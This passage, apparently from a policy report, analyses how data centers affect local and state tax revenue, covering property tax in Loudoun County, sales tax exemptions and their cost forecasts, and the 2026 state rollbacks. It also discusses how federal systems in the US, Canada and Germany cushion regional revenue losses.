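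An older forecast was further off. According to the internet industry group NetChoice, county staff projected around fiscal 2021 that the tax on equipment alone would raise $1.37 billion in fiscal 2026, or $1.06 billion in a downside case. If data centers paid $1.2 billion in all and about $330 million of that came from buildings and land, the equipment tax brought in less than $900 million, despite the industry's enormous growth.

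In 2023 the Board of Supervisors created a Revenue Stabilization Fund, with a target of 10 percent of annual property taxes from data centers. The fund held $80 million through fiscal 2025, and the next proposed budget included another $47.7 million to reach the target. Robert Wertz, the county's chief tax assessor, told Marketplace that the fund is meant to cover blips caused by wrong estimates (*"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end*, 2026). It is too small to cover a long decline.

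The county also spends some of the money on construction, which it can postpone more easily than salaries. Its six-year building plan draws $1.25 billion from local taxes, up from $903 million in the plan adopted two years earlier. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) describes the increase as "excess" data center revenue used in place of new debt. But the fiscal 2027 budget also adds 188 permanent positions, in a year when data centers provide 69 percent of the additional tax revenue.

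Because Loudoun County relies on growth, any limit on construction is expensive. Since March 2025, every new data center has needed the supervisors' approval, except for some projects already under way. In September 2026 the board delayed a vote that would have stopped 23 of those projects (Fitzgerald and Yurrita 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*). Another 44 million square feet is under development, so revenue could still grow a good deal.

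Marketplace reports that Loudoun County must keep approving data centers to maintain its revenue, because older ones pay less tax. A data center does pay less if its owner stops buying servers. But if owners kept replacing their servers at similar prices, revenue would level off when construction stopped, and the county's problem would be that its costs kept rising.

### Abilene and Boardman

Abilene, Texas, hosts the first site of Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The city agreed to waive 85 percent of the project's property tax for 20 years (Advisor Perspectives (2025)). Oracle estimates that the city will still receive about $30 million a year, partly from the workers who have moved in, and expects 1,000 long-term jobs, according to Texas Standard's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*. The tax agreement requires 357 jobs (Best of AI's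 *Crusoe's Project Stargate data center tax break in Abilene, Texas* (2025)). About 9,000 construction workers arrived before the long-term staff, and the city now has a housing shortage.

The school district stands to collect far more than the city, because Texas does not let school districts grant such abatements. *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025), by the consulting firm The Perryman Group, projects additional property tax of $166.7 million a year for the district, $21.6 million for the city and $20.2 million for the county once the site is fully running. These figures include tax on other growth that the project might bring.

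In 2023, local officials in Morrow County, Oregon, which has about 13,000 residents, approved tax breaks worth an estimated $1 billion for five more Amazon data centers, hoping to bring in $12 billion in spending (AP's *Amazon to receive $1 billion in tax breaks in eastern Oregon*). The program requires only 10 jobs per project (Good Jobs First's *Public got just ONE day's notice before final vote*). Amazon already had four data centers in the county, with several hundred jobs tied to them.

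Morrow County depends heavily on Amazon, even after granting it large tax breaks. The company owns close to half of the county's taxable property by value and pays about a third of its property taxes, according to the county assessor in the Hermiston Herald's *Eastern Oregon leaders praise data centers, look to future*. It also makes separate payments under its tax agreements. For a county this small, even a fraction of the normal tax on billions of dollars of property is a lot of money. Loudoun also relies on data centers, but they have many owners, so Morrow County is more exposed to one company's decisions about when to replace its servers.

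### Revenue and jobs for each $1 billion

Data center operators in Virginia reported $48.6 billion of investment and 1,610 new jobs in fiscal 2025, or 33 jobs per $1 billion. The state estimates that this investment will produce $2.08 billion in local taxes over five years, or about $8.6 million a year per $1 billion invested. The estimate does not account for any local incentives.

Revenue is higher at Loudoun's own rates. This estimate assumes that $300 million of each $1 billion goes into land and buildings, close to the Virginia average, and the rest into equipment. The land and buildings yield $2.4 million a year, and the equipment averages $8.7 million a year on the schedule above.

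For Abilene, we can calculate only an upper limit. The developer first planned to invest $3.5 billion. A later state filing, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), lists the ninth building alone at $6.3 billion. These add up to $9.8 billion, but the total investment is probably much larger.

The comparison with an office tower assumes a construction cost of $1,000 per square foot, so $1 billion buys a million square feet. It also uses the report's earlier figures of 150 square feet per worker and $20 of property tax per square foot.

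| For each $1 billion invested | Local revenue a year | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Loudoun's rates | $11.1 million | 33 (Virginia average) |
| Virginia average, fiscal 2025 | $8.6 million | 33 |
| Abilene, city only | At most $3.1 million | At most 102 |
| Morrow County, 2023 deal | Unknown; gave up $83 million in total | 4 required |
| Manhattan office tower | $20 million | 6,700 |

A tower that cost twice as much would still have about 100 times as many workers per $1 billion as a Virginia data center. The tower does not create these jobs, since its tenants could have rented elsewhere. But Virginia's participating data centers employ only 9,395 people, who would all fit in about 1.4 million square feet of offices.

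JLARC's typical data center has 50 workers and costs $250 million to $325 million, or 150 to 200 jobs per $1 billion. Virginia's average is lower partly because much of the spending replaces servers in buildings that already have staff. AI sites also cost more for their size. If the ninth building in Abilene employed one person per 5,000 square feet, it would have about 150 workers, or 23 per $1 billion. In Guadalupe County, Texas, a planned $14.5 billion campus is expected to have 480 jobs, or 33 per $1 billion, and comes with a $500 million abatement (The Real Deal's *Cloudburst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026)).

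### What school-aid formulas take back

States generally send more school aid to places with weak tax bases, so a county that gains a data center can lose some of its aid. The loss depends on which kinds of property the state counts.

Virginia requires each locality to pay a share of basic school costs, based on its real estate, residents' income and retail sales. Suppose a county's share is 50 percent, and real estate accounts for half of that. If data centers make up a quarter of the county's real estate, roughly the proportion in Loudoun, they raise its share by about 6 percentage points. The county would then receive about $60 million less state aid for every $1 billion of school costs that the state recognizes. The *2022 Virginia Data Center Report* (2022), from the industry group NVTC, counts this saving to the state's education budget as a benefit of data centers.

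Virginia's formula ignores business equipment, however. Loudoun therefore keeps all of its server tax, which is most of what data centers pay.

In Texas, the state decides how much money a school district needs and subtracts what the district can raise at a standard tax rate. Most of the $166.7 million projected for Abilene's schools would therefore replace state aid, saving the state money. If local revenue exceeded the district's needs, the state would take the excess. The district would keep the taxes it levies to repay school bonds, so it could build schools more cheaply.

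### If demand for compute falls or sites age

A company that doubts future demand can stop buying servers at once, and the county's revenue falls the next year. If owners had been replacing a fifth of their equipment each year, a one-year halt would lower the average taxed share from 30 percent to 22 percent. Assuming the equipment brings Loudoun about $900 million a year, the county would lose about $240 million, nearly twice the target for its stabilization fund.

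If data centers bought no servers for four years, every server would be at the 10 percent minimum and the equipment tax would be down by two-thirds, or $600 million. To replace that revenue, Loudoun would have to raise its property tax rate by about 35 cents, which would cost the owner of the average home about $2,550 a year. Such a long halt is unlikely because owners have spent heavily on buildings and power connections that they have reason to keep using. But servers could also become cheaper, and if replacements cost half as much, the equipment tax would fall by half even with every building full.

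An AI bust would hurt Loudoun and New York at the same time. Abilene would lose less tax revenue per dollar of lost property value, because it agreed to collect only 15 percent of the tax.

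## Tax exemptions for data centers and what they cost

Virginia exempts large data centers from sales tax on servers, so one in Loudoun County can buy $100 million of servers without paying the 6 percent tax that a family there pays on a laptop. Most states have similar exemptions. Levy (2026), in *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break*, cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of 38.

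The sales tax exemption is usually a state's most expensive tax break for data centers. It covers servers, racks, cooling equipment and backup generators. It often covers building materials too, and in Texas it also covers electricity. In return, a company promises to invest a minimum amount and create some jobs. Virginia requires $150 million and 50 jobs, and Texas requires $200 million and 20 jobs. Lawmakers mostly set these minimums when data centers were smaller, so nearly every new one qualifies. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), a report for the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, found that no state capped what one company could save or what the whole program could cost in a year.

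### Why the cost rises with each replacement of chips

Sales tax applies to every purchase, so a state that exempts servers gives up revenue each time the owner replaces them. Walczak (2026), in *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a National Taxpayers Union paper that defends the exemptions, writes that a cutting-edge data center is likely to move its servers to lighter work within three years and can use them there for another two or three. Factory machinery, by contrast, often lasts for decades.

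Suppose a data center in Ohio buys $700 million of equipment, as in the earlier example of a $1 billion site. The state's sales tax rate is 5.75 percent. For simplicity, the table keeps prices constant and treats all of the equipment as servers, although cooling and electrical systems last much longer.

| How often the owner replaces the equipment | Purchases over 15 years | Sales tax the state waives |
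|---|---|---|
| Never | $0.7 billion | $40 million |
| Every five years | $2.1 billion | $121 million |
| Every three years | $3.5 billion | $201 million |

Some Ohio agreements can last 40 years. If the equipment were replaced every five years, the state would waive $322 million in tax over those 40 years, almost half the price of the first set of equipment. The state keeps giving up revenue on a building long after construction ends, and each new building adds to the total.

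### The state gives up revenue and the county collects it

Loudoun County taxes the same servers as property. Of the 6 percent sales tax there, 4.3 percentage points would go to the state, 0.7 to regional transportation and 1 to the county. The table shows yearly averages for a $1 billion data center that replaces its $700 million of equipment every five years.

| Government | Sales tax given up | Property tax collected |
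|---|---|---|
| State of Virginia | $6.0 million | none |
| Northern Virginia region | $1.0 million | none |
| Loudoun County | $1.4 million | $11.1 million |

Loudoun County comes out far ahead, while Virginia pays for most of the exemption, though the state also collects income tax from the workers and pays somewhat less in school aid. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center company Equinix, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution in *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026) that the exemption moves tax from the state to local governments. It does so only where the local government collects its property tax. Abilene waives 85 percent of that tax, and critics in Georgia have accused Fulton County of assessing data centers too low.

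Local governments also lose sales tax when a state grants the exemption, and they usually have no say in the decision. Georgia's local governments lost about $136 million this way in fiscal 2025, according to an early state estimate.

### Forecasts and outcomes

State officials have badly underestimated the cost of these exemptions. The official figures in the table show mistaken forecasts, except in the Illinois row, which shows growth between two years.

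| State | Period | Earlier figure | Later figure | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Fiscal 2026 | $327 million | $2.5 billion | Governor's Office of Planning and Budget, tax expenditure reports |
| Ohio | Fiscal 2025 (forecast), 2025 (outcome) | $136 million | $1.57 billion | Department of Taxation |
| Texas | Fiscal 2025 | $130 million | $1.0 billion | Comptroller, reports on tax exemptions, 2023 and 2025 |
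| Virginia | Fiscal 2022 | $81 million | $411 million | State's annual evaluations of economic incentives |
| Illinois | 2020 and 2023 | $10 million | $371 million | Department of Commerce, annual program reports |

Georgia's two figures are only about eight months apart, and both are projections. They cover state and local sales tax under two separate exemptions.

The Ohio Department of Taxation's *Tax Expenditure Report* based its November 2024 forecast on past use of the exemption. The department had little data because fewer than 10 companies had claimed it before 2024, and taxpayer privacy rules stopped the department from releasing their totals. CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected* gives the department's later figures as $554.9 million for 2024 and $1.57 billion for 2025.

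The later Ohio figures may be too high. At a rate of 5.75 percent, $1.57 billion of tax implies $27.3 billion of purchases. The governor's office says data centers with exemptions reported $27.2 billion of investment in 2025. The two amounts are so close that the department may have applied the tax rate to all of that investment, including things sales tax would not cover, such as construction wages. Even if it did, the true figure would be many times the forecast.

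The gap in Virginia arose instead because officials changed their method between one annual evaluation and the next, correcting their estimate of a cost the state had already borne. The legislative auditor, JLARC, put the cost for fiscal 2023 at $928.6 million, including $683 million in state revenue. Levy reported that by 2026 the exemption cost about $1.6 billion a year.

Texas will probably have to revise its cost estimate again. In 2025, the comptroller forecast that the exemption would cost $3.2 billion over two years, but the office told senators in July 2026 that the next forecast would be much higher, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The state had approved 59 more data centers for the exemption that year and expected to approve about 10 more each month. In Illinois, the yearly cost recently reached $1 billion, according to an earlier Tribune article.

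The mistake mattered because lawmakers had been judging the exemption as if it cost less than a tenth of what it did. It did not cause a budget shortfall, since Ohio had not counted on collecting the missing $1.4 billion.

### What states do not disclose

LeRoy and Tarczynska found 32 states with tax breaks designed for data centers, and 12 of those states did not publish even a total cost. The 12 included Indiana, North Carolina and Utah, which all have substantial or growing data center industries. Good Jobs First later raised its count of states that don't publish the cost to at least 14, according to *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026).

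Cost figures can be missing or out of date even when a state isn't trying to hide them. Indiana, for example, had so few companies using the exemption that publishing a total might have revealed one company's tax. Iowa publishes its figures only every five years, so the number available in early 2025, $151 million, dated from 2020. Illinois used to publish the yearly cost but stopped after fiscal 2023.

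Good Jobs First argues that an accounting standard, GASB Statement 77, already requires governments to disclose these exemptions. The standard covers agreements in which a government gives up tax and a company promises something in return, such as jobs. Most of the exemptions fit that description, though some states evidently interpret the standard differently.

A published total of forgone tax also doesn't show whether companies meet the conditions of their exemptions. By July 2026, Texas had audited only 20 of its 138 exempt data centers and found six in breach, at least four of them for creating too few jobs. Those six must repay the tax. Companies can use the exemption from the start but have five years to meet the conditions, so Texas cannot yet judge most of them.

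### Whether the revenue is really lost

Walczak objects to calling any of this forgone revenue a loss. Economists broadly agree that a sales tax should fall on what households buy, not on what businesses use to produce it. When a state taxes business purchases, it taxes the same product several times, a problem called tax pyramiding. A grocery chain, for example, uses data centers to process payments, track stock and run payroll, so a tax on servers would slightly raise grocery prices even in a state that exempts food.

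Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 automatically exempt manufacturing equipment, which is the treatment data center operators want. Only New York and West Virginia give it to all data centers, while most others require an agreement or minimum investment. One view is that data center exemptions look like special favors because states attached conditions to an ordinary exemption. Texas gives up $11.5 billion a year by exempting property that manufacturers use, far more than it gives up on data centers, and that exemption draws little criticism. Ohio's exemption for factories cost an estimated $2.4 billion in fiscal 2025.

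The Tax Foundation modeled what a data center with $1 billion of investment and $33 million of annual profit would owe if it paid the average sales tax rate. The tax would be $58.3 million in the first year and an average of $9.7 million a year after that, or 29 percent of annual profit. That share depends heavily on the assumption that the owner earns only 3.3 percent a year on the investment. At twice that profit, the later tax would still take about 15 percent.

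The principle of exempting business inputs is sound, but it works only if states tax the final sale. New York comes closest, since it exempts servers and probably taxes AI services as software. At the start of 2026, California taxed the servers but not the AI service. In Virginia, a household can subscribe to an AI model without paying sales tax, and the company that runs the model may have paid none on its servers either. Walczak would answer that businesses buy most data center services and use them to make other things, which states can tax when the businesses sell them.

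New York's approach also suits a city that depends on knowledge work, because the revenue from a tax on servers would go to the place that hosts them, not to the city that lost the office jobs.

How much revenue a state has lost depends on what the exemption is compared with. The loss is zero if sales tax should never apply to business equipment, but if the tax would otherwise apply, the loss is the tax rate times the value of everything data centers bought. Ohio's forecasters used the second definition and listed the exemption for factories alongside the one for data centers. They warned that repeal would raise a different amount, usually less, because companies would change what they buy and where.

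These measures differ widely in Georgia. The headline cost of the exemption is $2.5 billion for fiscal 2026. In a fiscal note, the Georgia Governor's Office of Planning and Budget estimated that ending the exemption for data centers would raise $365 million to $479 million for the state in fiscal 2027 and $543 million to $775 million in fiscal 2028. Local governments would gain up to $677 million in fiscal 2028. The highest state and local estimates for 2028 total about $1.45 billion. Much of the remaining gap must come from different assumptions about how much data centers buy, since both estimates are official and cover much the same purchases.

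### Whether the exemptions cause the investment

A tax exemption loses a state no revenue if the data center would otherwise have gone elsewhere. In a 2018 review of 30 studies of business incentives, Timothy Bartik, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute, concluded that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive them. The rest would have made a similar choice anyway.

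In a 2020 paper, Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar compared counties that used incentives to win a large company with the runners-up. The winners gained roughly 1,500 jobs in the company's own industry, about as many as the average deal promised. But Slattery and Zidar found no strong evidence that these deals made the wider local economy grow faster. They studied deals with individual companies, most of which employ many more people than a data center does.

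Data centers may be more sensitive to taxes than most businesses because they spend heavily on equipment, hire few people and can serve customers far away. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies using Virginia's exemption would not have come to the state without it. Virginia was losing projects to North Carolina and other states in the late 2000s, before it offered the exemption, and its industry grew quickly afterward. Demand for cloud computing and other conditions also changed in those years.

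University of Georgia researchers have sharply lowered their estimate of how much data center activity the state's tax exemption brings in. In 2022 they credited the exemption with 90 percent of that activity, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *Weighing the costs and benefits of data centers in Georgia*. Three years later they estimated that 70 percent of the data centers would have come anyway, which leaves 30 percent attributable to the exemption, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary* (2025).

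The auditors had to correct the job figures in their summary within weeks, as the state's public broadcaster reported (GPB, 2026). The corrected totals are 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 jobs running data centers. These are 30 percent of the original figures, so the first version evidently counted jobs at data centers that would have come without the exemption.

Georgia's tax exemption for data centers cost the state government $474.2 million in 2025 and brought in $41.5 million in other state taxes. The net cost was about $42,600 per job, or about $264,000 per job if only permanent jobs are counted.

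These figures also show how much depends on the estimate of causation. If 30 percent of data center activity produced $41.5 million in other state taxes, all of it would produce about $138 million. The change in state revenue from a repeal is then:

ΔR = (1 − m) × (T + B) − B

- m is the share of data center investment that would leave the state.
- T is the sales tax now waived, $474 million.
- B is the other state tax that data centers bring in, $138 million.

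| Share of investment that would leave | Change in Georgia's yearly state revenue |
|---|---|
| 30% (the 2025 study) | +$290 million |
| 77% | none |
| 90% (the 2022 study) | −$77 million |

The state would gain from repeal unless more than three-quarters of the investment left. Counties could still lose property tax, which the calculation leaves out. Nathan Jensen, who studies economic development at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that a state that lost half the investment but taxed the rest in full would still collect more sales tax than it does now.

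California taxes data center equipment in full. It has 11.7 percent of the existing data centers in the seven leading states but 3.7 percent of those planned in the same states. Walczak sees this as a sign that taxes drive investment away. They probably do to some extent, but California also has expensive land and electricity, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to taxes.

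Electricity and land may matter more than taxes in deciding where to build data centers almost everywhere. Dick Lavine, a former fiscal analyst at the research group Every Texan, told The Texas Tribune that taxes were far from the most important factor. The Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains* supports exempting equipment in every industry, but concedes that states did not need to outbid one another because the boom brought enough projects for all of them.

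### Why states offer the exemptions anyway

In 1986 the economists George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski published a model of governments competing for investment. In the model, many similar places share a fixed national stock of capital, meaning buildings and equipment, which can move freely between them. Each government taxes the capital within its borders to pay for public services.

When one government raises its tax on capital, some capital moves to other places, which gain what the first one lost. Each government counts only its own loss, so it sees the tax as more costly than it is for the country as a whole. It therefore sets the tax too low and provides too few services. If all governments raised the tax together, capital would have nowhere better to go, and they would all be better off.

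A simple example with two states shows when this applies to data centers. Each state starts with $10 billion of data centers, which bring in $111 million a year in property tax at Loudoun's rates. Sales tax on the equipment would add $84 million. Suppose that if only one state exempts equipment from sales tax, 90 percent of the other's data centers move there. The table shows yearly state and local revenue for a state choosing whether to exempt equipment.

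| This state's policy | The other state taxes equipment | The other state exempts equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes equipment | $195 million | $20 million |
| Exempts equipment | $211 million | $111 million |

Each state collects more by exempting data centers, whatever the other does. Both therefore grant the exemption, and each collects $111 million instead of the $195 million it would have collected if neither had.

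The trap disappears if data centers are less mobile. If only 30 percent would move, a state collects more by taxing equipment whatever its neighbor does. At these rates, a state gains revenue by exempting equipment first only if more than 76 percent of the other state's data centers would move. It gains by matching a neighbor's exemption if more than 43 percent of its own would otherwise leave. An exemption is therefore much easier to justify when other states already offer one, which helps explain how the policy spread.

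Each data center is unusually valuable to a local government that taxes property at Loudoun's level. At Virginia's average local revenue of $8.6 million per $1 billion, being the first to exempt data centers would pay off only if 98 percent of them moved.

The model leaves out jobs and makes the strong assumption that the stock of capital is fixed, when a tax in every state could reduce the total number of data centers or push some abroad. Some economists welcome tax competition because they think it restrains governments that would otherwise waste money. Still, the model suggests that repealing an exemption becomes safer for each state as others repeal theirs.

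### The reversal in 2026

Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict tax breaks for data centers, and eight states passed one, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). The center, a research group in Washington, favors repeal. Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Tax counted 28 states that considered cutting back, out of 38 with incentives.

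| State | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Maine | Repealed all its tax subsidies for data centers, by CBPP's count |
| Washington | Ended the exemption for replacement servers and refurbished sites |
| Arizona | Stopped granting new exemptions for three years |
| Illinois | Governor stopped processing new agreements from July 1 |
| Ohio | Governor paused new requests |
| Virginia | Kept the exemption and added a tax on data centers' electricity |

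CBPP describes Maine as the only state to repeal all its tax breaks for data centers. Walczak's table for June 2026 still lists a conditional exemption there, so CBPP and Walczak may be counting different tax breaks. Maine has few data centers, so its repeal is weak evidence of how the industry would respond in a larger state.

Washington still lets new data centers buy their first servers without paying sales tax, but replacement servers are now taxable. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) reported that the governor's office expects the change to raise $60 million a year. An owner who has already paid for a building and a power connection is unlikely to abandon them over a tax on servers, so the state risks losing less investment than it would by taxing the first set. Existing owners have a fair complaint, since the law had promised them the exemption until at least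 2048. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the exemption for new data centers as well.

Georgia's lawmakers made a much smaller change, requiring data centers to pay a tenth of the usual sales tax on $15 million of purchases a year. At a combined rate of 8 percent, that comes to $120,000 a year.

**Virginia.** A dispute over the exemption delayed the state budget for months. Senate Democrats wanted to end the exemption and House Democrats wanted to keep it, and the regular session closed without a budget. In late June, with the budget due by the end of the fiscal year on June 30, the legislature kept the exemption and created the country's first statewide tax on the electricity that data centers use, according to Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*.

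The exemption still runs until 2035, and the largest investors can extend it to 2040 or 2050, according to the law firm Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*. Like Hermiston's electricity fees, the new tax should bring in steadier revenue than a tax on servers.

On May 27, 2026, Governor Mike DeWine told the Ohio Tax Credit Authority to stop considering new requests for data center tax exemptions while a legislative committee studied data centers. BG Independent Media's *DeWine pauses tax exemptions for data new centers* reproduces his announcement. Companies that already had exemptions kept them, so Ohio had not repealed its exemption, although some accounts imply that it had and Walczak's table lists the state among those that tax data center equipment in full.

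The legislature voted in 2025 to end new exemptions, but DeWine vetoed that part of the budget. In 2026 a broader bill that would have halved the tax break stalled before the summer recess. WYSU's *DeWine* (2026) reported that DeWine has said the pause will last until he leaves office, which leaves the decision to the next governor. A bill to bar new exemptions from October 2027 had only its first Senate hearing in late November, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026).

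Even if that bill passed, Ohio would recover little at first. Amazon, Meta and Google signed agreements between 2014 and 2018 that exempt all their current and future data centers in the state. The agreements last up to 40 years if a company invests $8 billion. The three companies account for about three-quarters of Ohio's data center development, according to Cleveland.com's *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026). If their share of the exemption is the same, at most about $390 million of the $1.57 billion was open to change in 2025, and other companies' existing agreements protect part of that.

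## How national and state governments spread a regional loss

A local tax on servers raises money only for the place that hosts them, so a city that loses knowledge work has to get help from its state or the federal government, which also tax other places. Some of that help is automatic, because a laid-off worker's federal tax bill falls at once and certain aid formulas pay more to places whose incomes drop. Legislators have to vote for any other help.

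### Why economists give this job to the national government

Fiscal federalism is the study of which level of government should do what. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, sets out the usual guidelines. Local governments should provide services that mainly benefit their own residents, while the central government should steady the economy in a slump and support the poor.

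The central government has both tasks because people and money cross local borders easily. If a city cuts taxes to revive its economy, residents spend most of the gain on things made elsewhere. If it taxes the rich heavily to help the poor, it risks losing the rich and attracting more of the poor. Cities still help the poor to some extent, since people who dislike seeing poverty near their homes will pay to reduce it, as *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures* points out, but they will probably help too little.

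The economist Richard Musgrave applied the same reasoning to taxes in 1983. He recommended that national governments levy progressive taxes on income that can move, and that local governments tax land and buildings. New York City's income tax and Seattle's tax on high salaries both go against that advice, and remote work has made them riskier. Agrawal and Chen (2026), in *State and Local Tax Policy in a Time of Telework*, use Census data to show that teleworkers are more likely than other workers to move to another state, and that they save more in state taxes when they do.

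Insurance works best for temporary losses. A region draws money in bad years and pays in during good ones, so over time nobody is much worse off. If the loss is permanent, the payments never reverse and become redistribution from other regions. That may still be fair, but it needs a different justification, and critics such as the economist Ronald McKinnon argue that it delays the relocation and wage changes that would help a declining region recover. Of the two main risks to New York's budget, an AI investment bust would be mostly temporary, while the replacement of office workers might be permanent.

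### How much of a state's loss Washington absorbs

In 1996 Pierfederico Asdrubali, Bent Sørensen and Oved Yosha measured how Americans cushion a fall in their state's output. They compared the fall in output with the falls in residents' income, their income after federal taxes and transfers, and their consumption. The table shows at which of these steps the shock shrank, on average, between 1963 and 1990.

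| What absorbed the shock | Share |
|---|---|
| Income from investments in other states | 39% |
| Federal taxes and transfers | 13% |
| Saving and borrowing | 23% |
| Nothing: residents consumed less | 25% |

Estimates of the share of a regional loss that the federal government absorbs vary widely. In 1992, Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Jeffrey Sachs put it at between a third and a half, and Jürgen von Hagen put it at about 10 percent. In 2013, James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote estimated about 25 percent, mostly because people paid less federal tax. Part of the disagreement is about whether to count lasting gaps between rich and poor states along with yearly changes in income. Tamim Bayoumi and Paul Masson separated the two in 1995 and estimated that federal taxes and transfers offset 22 cents of each dollar of a long-run income gap between American states and 31 cents of each dollar of a short-run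 change. For Canada, the figures were 39 cents and 17 cents.

All of these studies measure the effects on residents, which are quite different from the effects on their city's budget. In the earlier example, the New Yorker who lost a $150,000 job stops paying about $24,700 in federal income tax and $11,500 in payroll tax, so lower federal taxes offset about 24 percent of the lost salary. Unemployment insurance pays the worker roughly $23,000 over the first six months, then ends. New York City's government gets none of this relief directly.

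Investment income helps the city more. Residents who own shares in AI companies may receive part of what the city's office workers lose, and the city taxes their dividends and gains. These shareholders are mostly well off, so their income does little for a laid-off junior analyst, though it may help the city's budget considerably.

### Why states and cities cut spending in a slump

A national government can borrow when revenue falls, but almost every American state is required by its constitution or by law to balance its budget. State law has required New York City to do the same since its fiscal crisis of the 1970s. These governments may borrow to build a school but generally not to pay its teachers. Oates supports such limits because a local government that expects a bailout has less reason to weigh the cost of its programs.

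State revenue falls in a downturn just as more people qualify for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes that states help fund. A state that has used up its reserves then has to cut spending or raise taxes, and both make the slump a little worse. James Poterba, who studied the state budget crises of the late 1980s, estimated that states with strict rules against deficits cut spending by $44 for every $100 of unexpected deficit, compared with $17 in states with weak rules.

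Congress has sometimes given extra aid to state, local and tribal governments, as in 2021, when it provided $350 billion to help them through the pandemic. But it approves such aid case by case, usually for a national emergency, so a city that lost office jobs while the national economy grew would have a weak claim.

No city can run a deficit forever, so a permanent loss would eventually force it to change spending or taxes, and the balanced-budget rule only determines how soon. More time still helps, because a city with a few years' notice can cut jobs by not replacing people who retire.

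State governments could make up part of a city's loss through their school-aid formulas, though the record from industrial automation is discouraging. *Industrial automation and local public goods* reports that American governments in places more exposed to automation suffered significant falls in revenue and spending per person. Most of the cuts fell on schools, mainly because state support declined, and students' test scores fell too. The states were evidently losing revenue at the same time as these places.

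### What Canada and Germany would do

A country can build support for weak regions into a permanent formula. Equalization, in which a government tops up the revenue of regions with weak tax bases, is a major part of public finance in Canada, Germany and Australia. The United States has no general national program of this kind, although individual states equalize funding among their own school districts.

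Canada's federal government calculates how much each province could raise per person at average tax rates, counting income, business profit, consumption, property and part of its natural resource revenue. It then uses federal taxes to top up provinces below the ten-province average. Provinces above the average receive nothing and pay nothing directly.

Germany adjusts each state's share of value-added tax, a tax on consumption, according to the state's revenue per person, including most of what its municipalities collect. A state above the average gives up 63 percent of the difference, and a state below it gains 63 percent. The federal government then covers 80 percent of any remaining gap below 99.75 percent of the average.

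Suppose the average region can raise $10,000 per person and a rich one can raise $13,000. The table shows how much the rich region can spend after its tax base shrinks, assuming the average stays the same and ignoring the years the Canadian formula takes to catch up.

| Revenue per person after equalization | Region can raise $13,000 | Falls to $11,000 | Falls to $9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $13,000 | $11,000 | $9,000 |
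| Canada | $13,000 | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| Germany | $11,110 | $10,370 | $9,906 |

When a rich region becomes less rich, it bears the whole loss in Canada and the United States but only 37 percent of it in Germany. If the region falls below the average, Canada starts making equalization payments to it. Ontario, long the country's industrial center, received its first payment in 2009–10, after its factories declined and high oil prices raised the average. Canada limits how fast total payments can grow, so when a province as large as Ontario starts to qualify, the other recipients may get less.

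Alberta shows the limits of equalization as insurance. Its revenue dropped by several billion dollars when oil prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, but it received no equalization because it was still richer than average. A separate federal program covers sudden losses, but the law then capped payments at $60 per person, so Alberta received about $250 million. New York or San Francisco would probably be in the same position after a wave of job losses, poorer than before but still richer than most places.

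The United States does have one large program with an equalizing formula, Medicaid. The formula sets a state's share of the cost as:

State share = 0.45 × (state income per person ÷ national income per person)²

The federal government pays at least 50 percent of Medicaid costs, even in rich states. New York's income per person is about a sixth above the national figure, so under the formula alone the state would pay more than 60 percent, but the minimum federal share reduces that to 50. The federal share would start to rise, giving the state extra protection, only once its income per person fell to about 5 percent above the national figure, a drop of roughly a tenth relative to the country.

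Strong insurance weakens a region's reason to attract employers. A rich German state loses only 37 cents when its revenue falls by a euro, but it also keeps only 37 cents when its revenue rises by a euro. Oates notes that equalization can also be unfair to individuals, because some of the money comes from poor households in rich regions and goes to fairly rich people in poor ones. Agrawal and Fox conclude that AI "reinforces—rather than overturns" the trade-offs that economists of federalism already knew.

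### Who else loses when a rich region declines

Rich regions help pay for the rest of the country. *Giving or Getting?* (Holland and Schumacher, 2025), a Rockefeller Institute of Government study, compares the federal taxes collected from each state with the federal money spent there. New York's budget office collaborated on the study and has an interest in showing that the state is shortchanged, but the pattern is much the same for other rich states. A negative figure below means a state paid in more than it received.

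| State | Average yearly balance, 2015–2023, without Covid aid | Balance per person, 2023, with Covid aid |
|---|---|---|
| California | −$29.0 billion | +$342 |
| New Jersey | −$26.5 billion | −$2,011 |
| New York | −$23.1 billion | +$674 |
| Massachusetts | −$12.1 billion | −$967 |
| Washington | −$3.8 billion | −$7 |
| Virginia | +$91.4 billion | +$16,650 |

Most states receive more federal money than they send because the federal government spends more than it collects and borrows the difference. The average balance in 2023 was $4,099 per person. Axios' *Which states get more federal money than they send* (2025) reports that, excluding Covid aid, 13 states were net contributors in 2022, and that Massachusetts made the largest net contribution per person, at $4,846.

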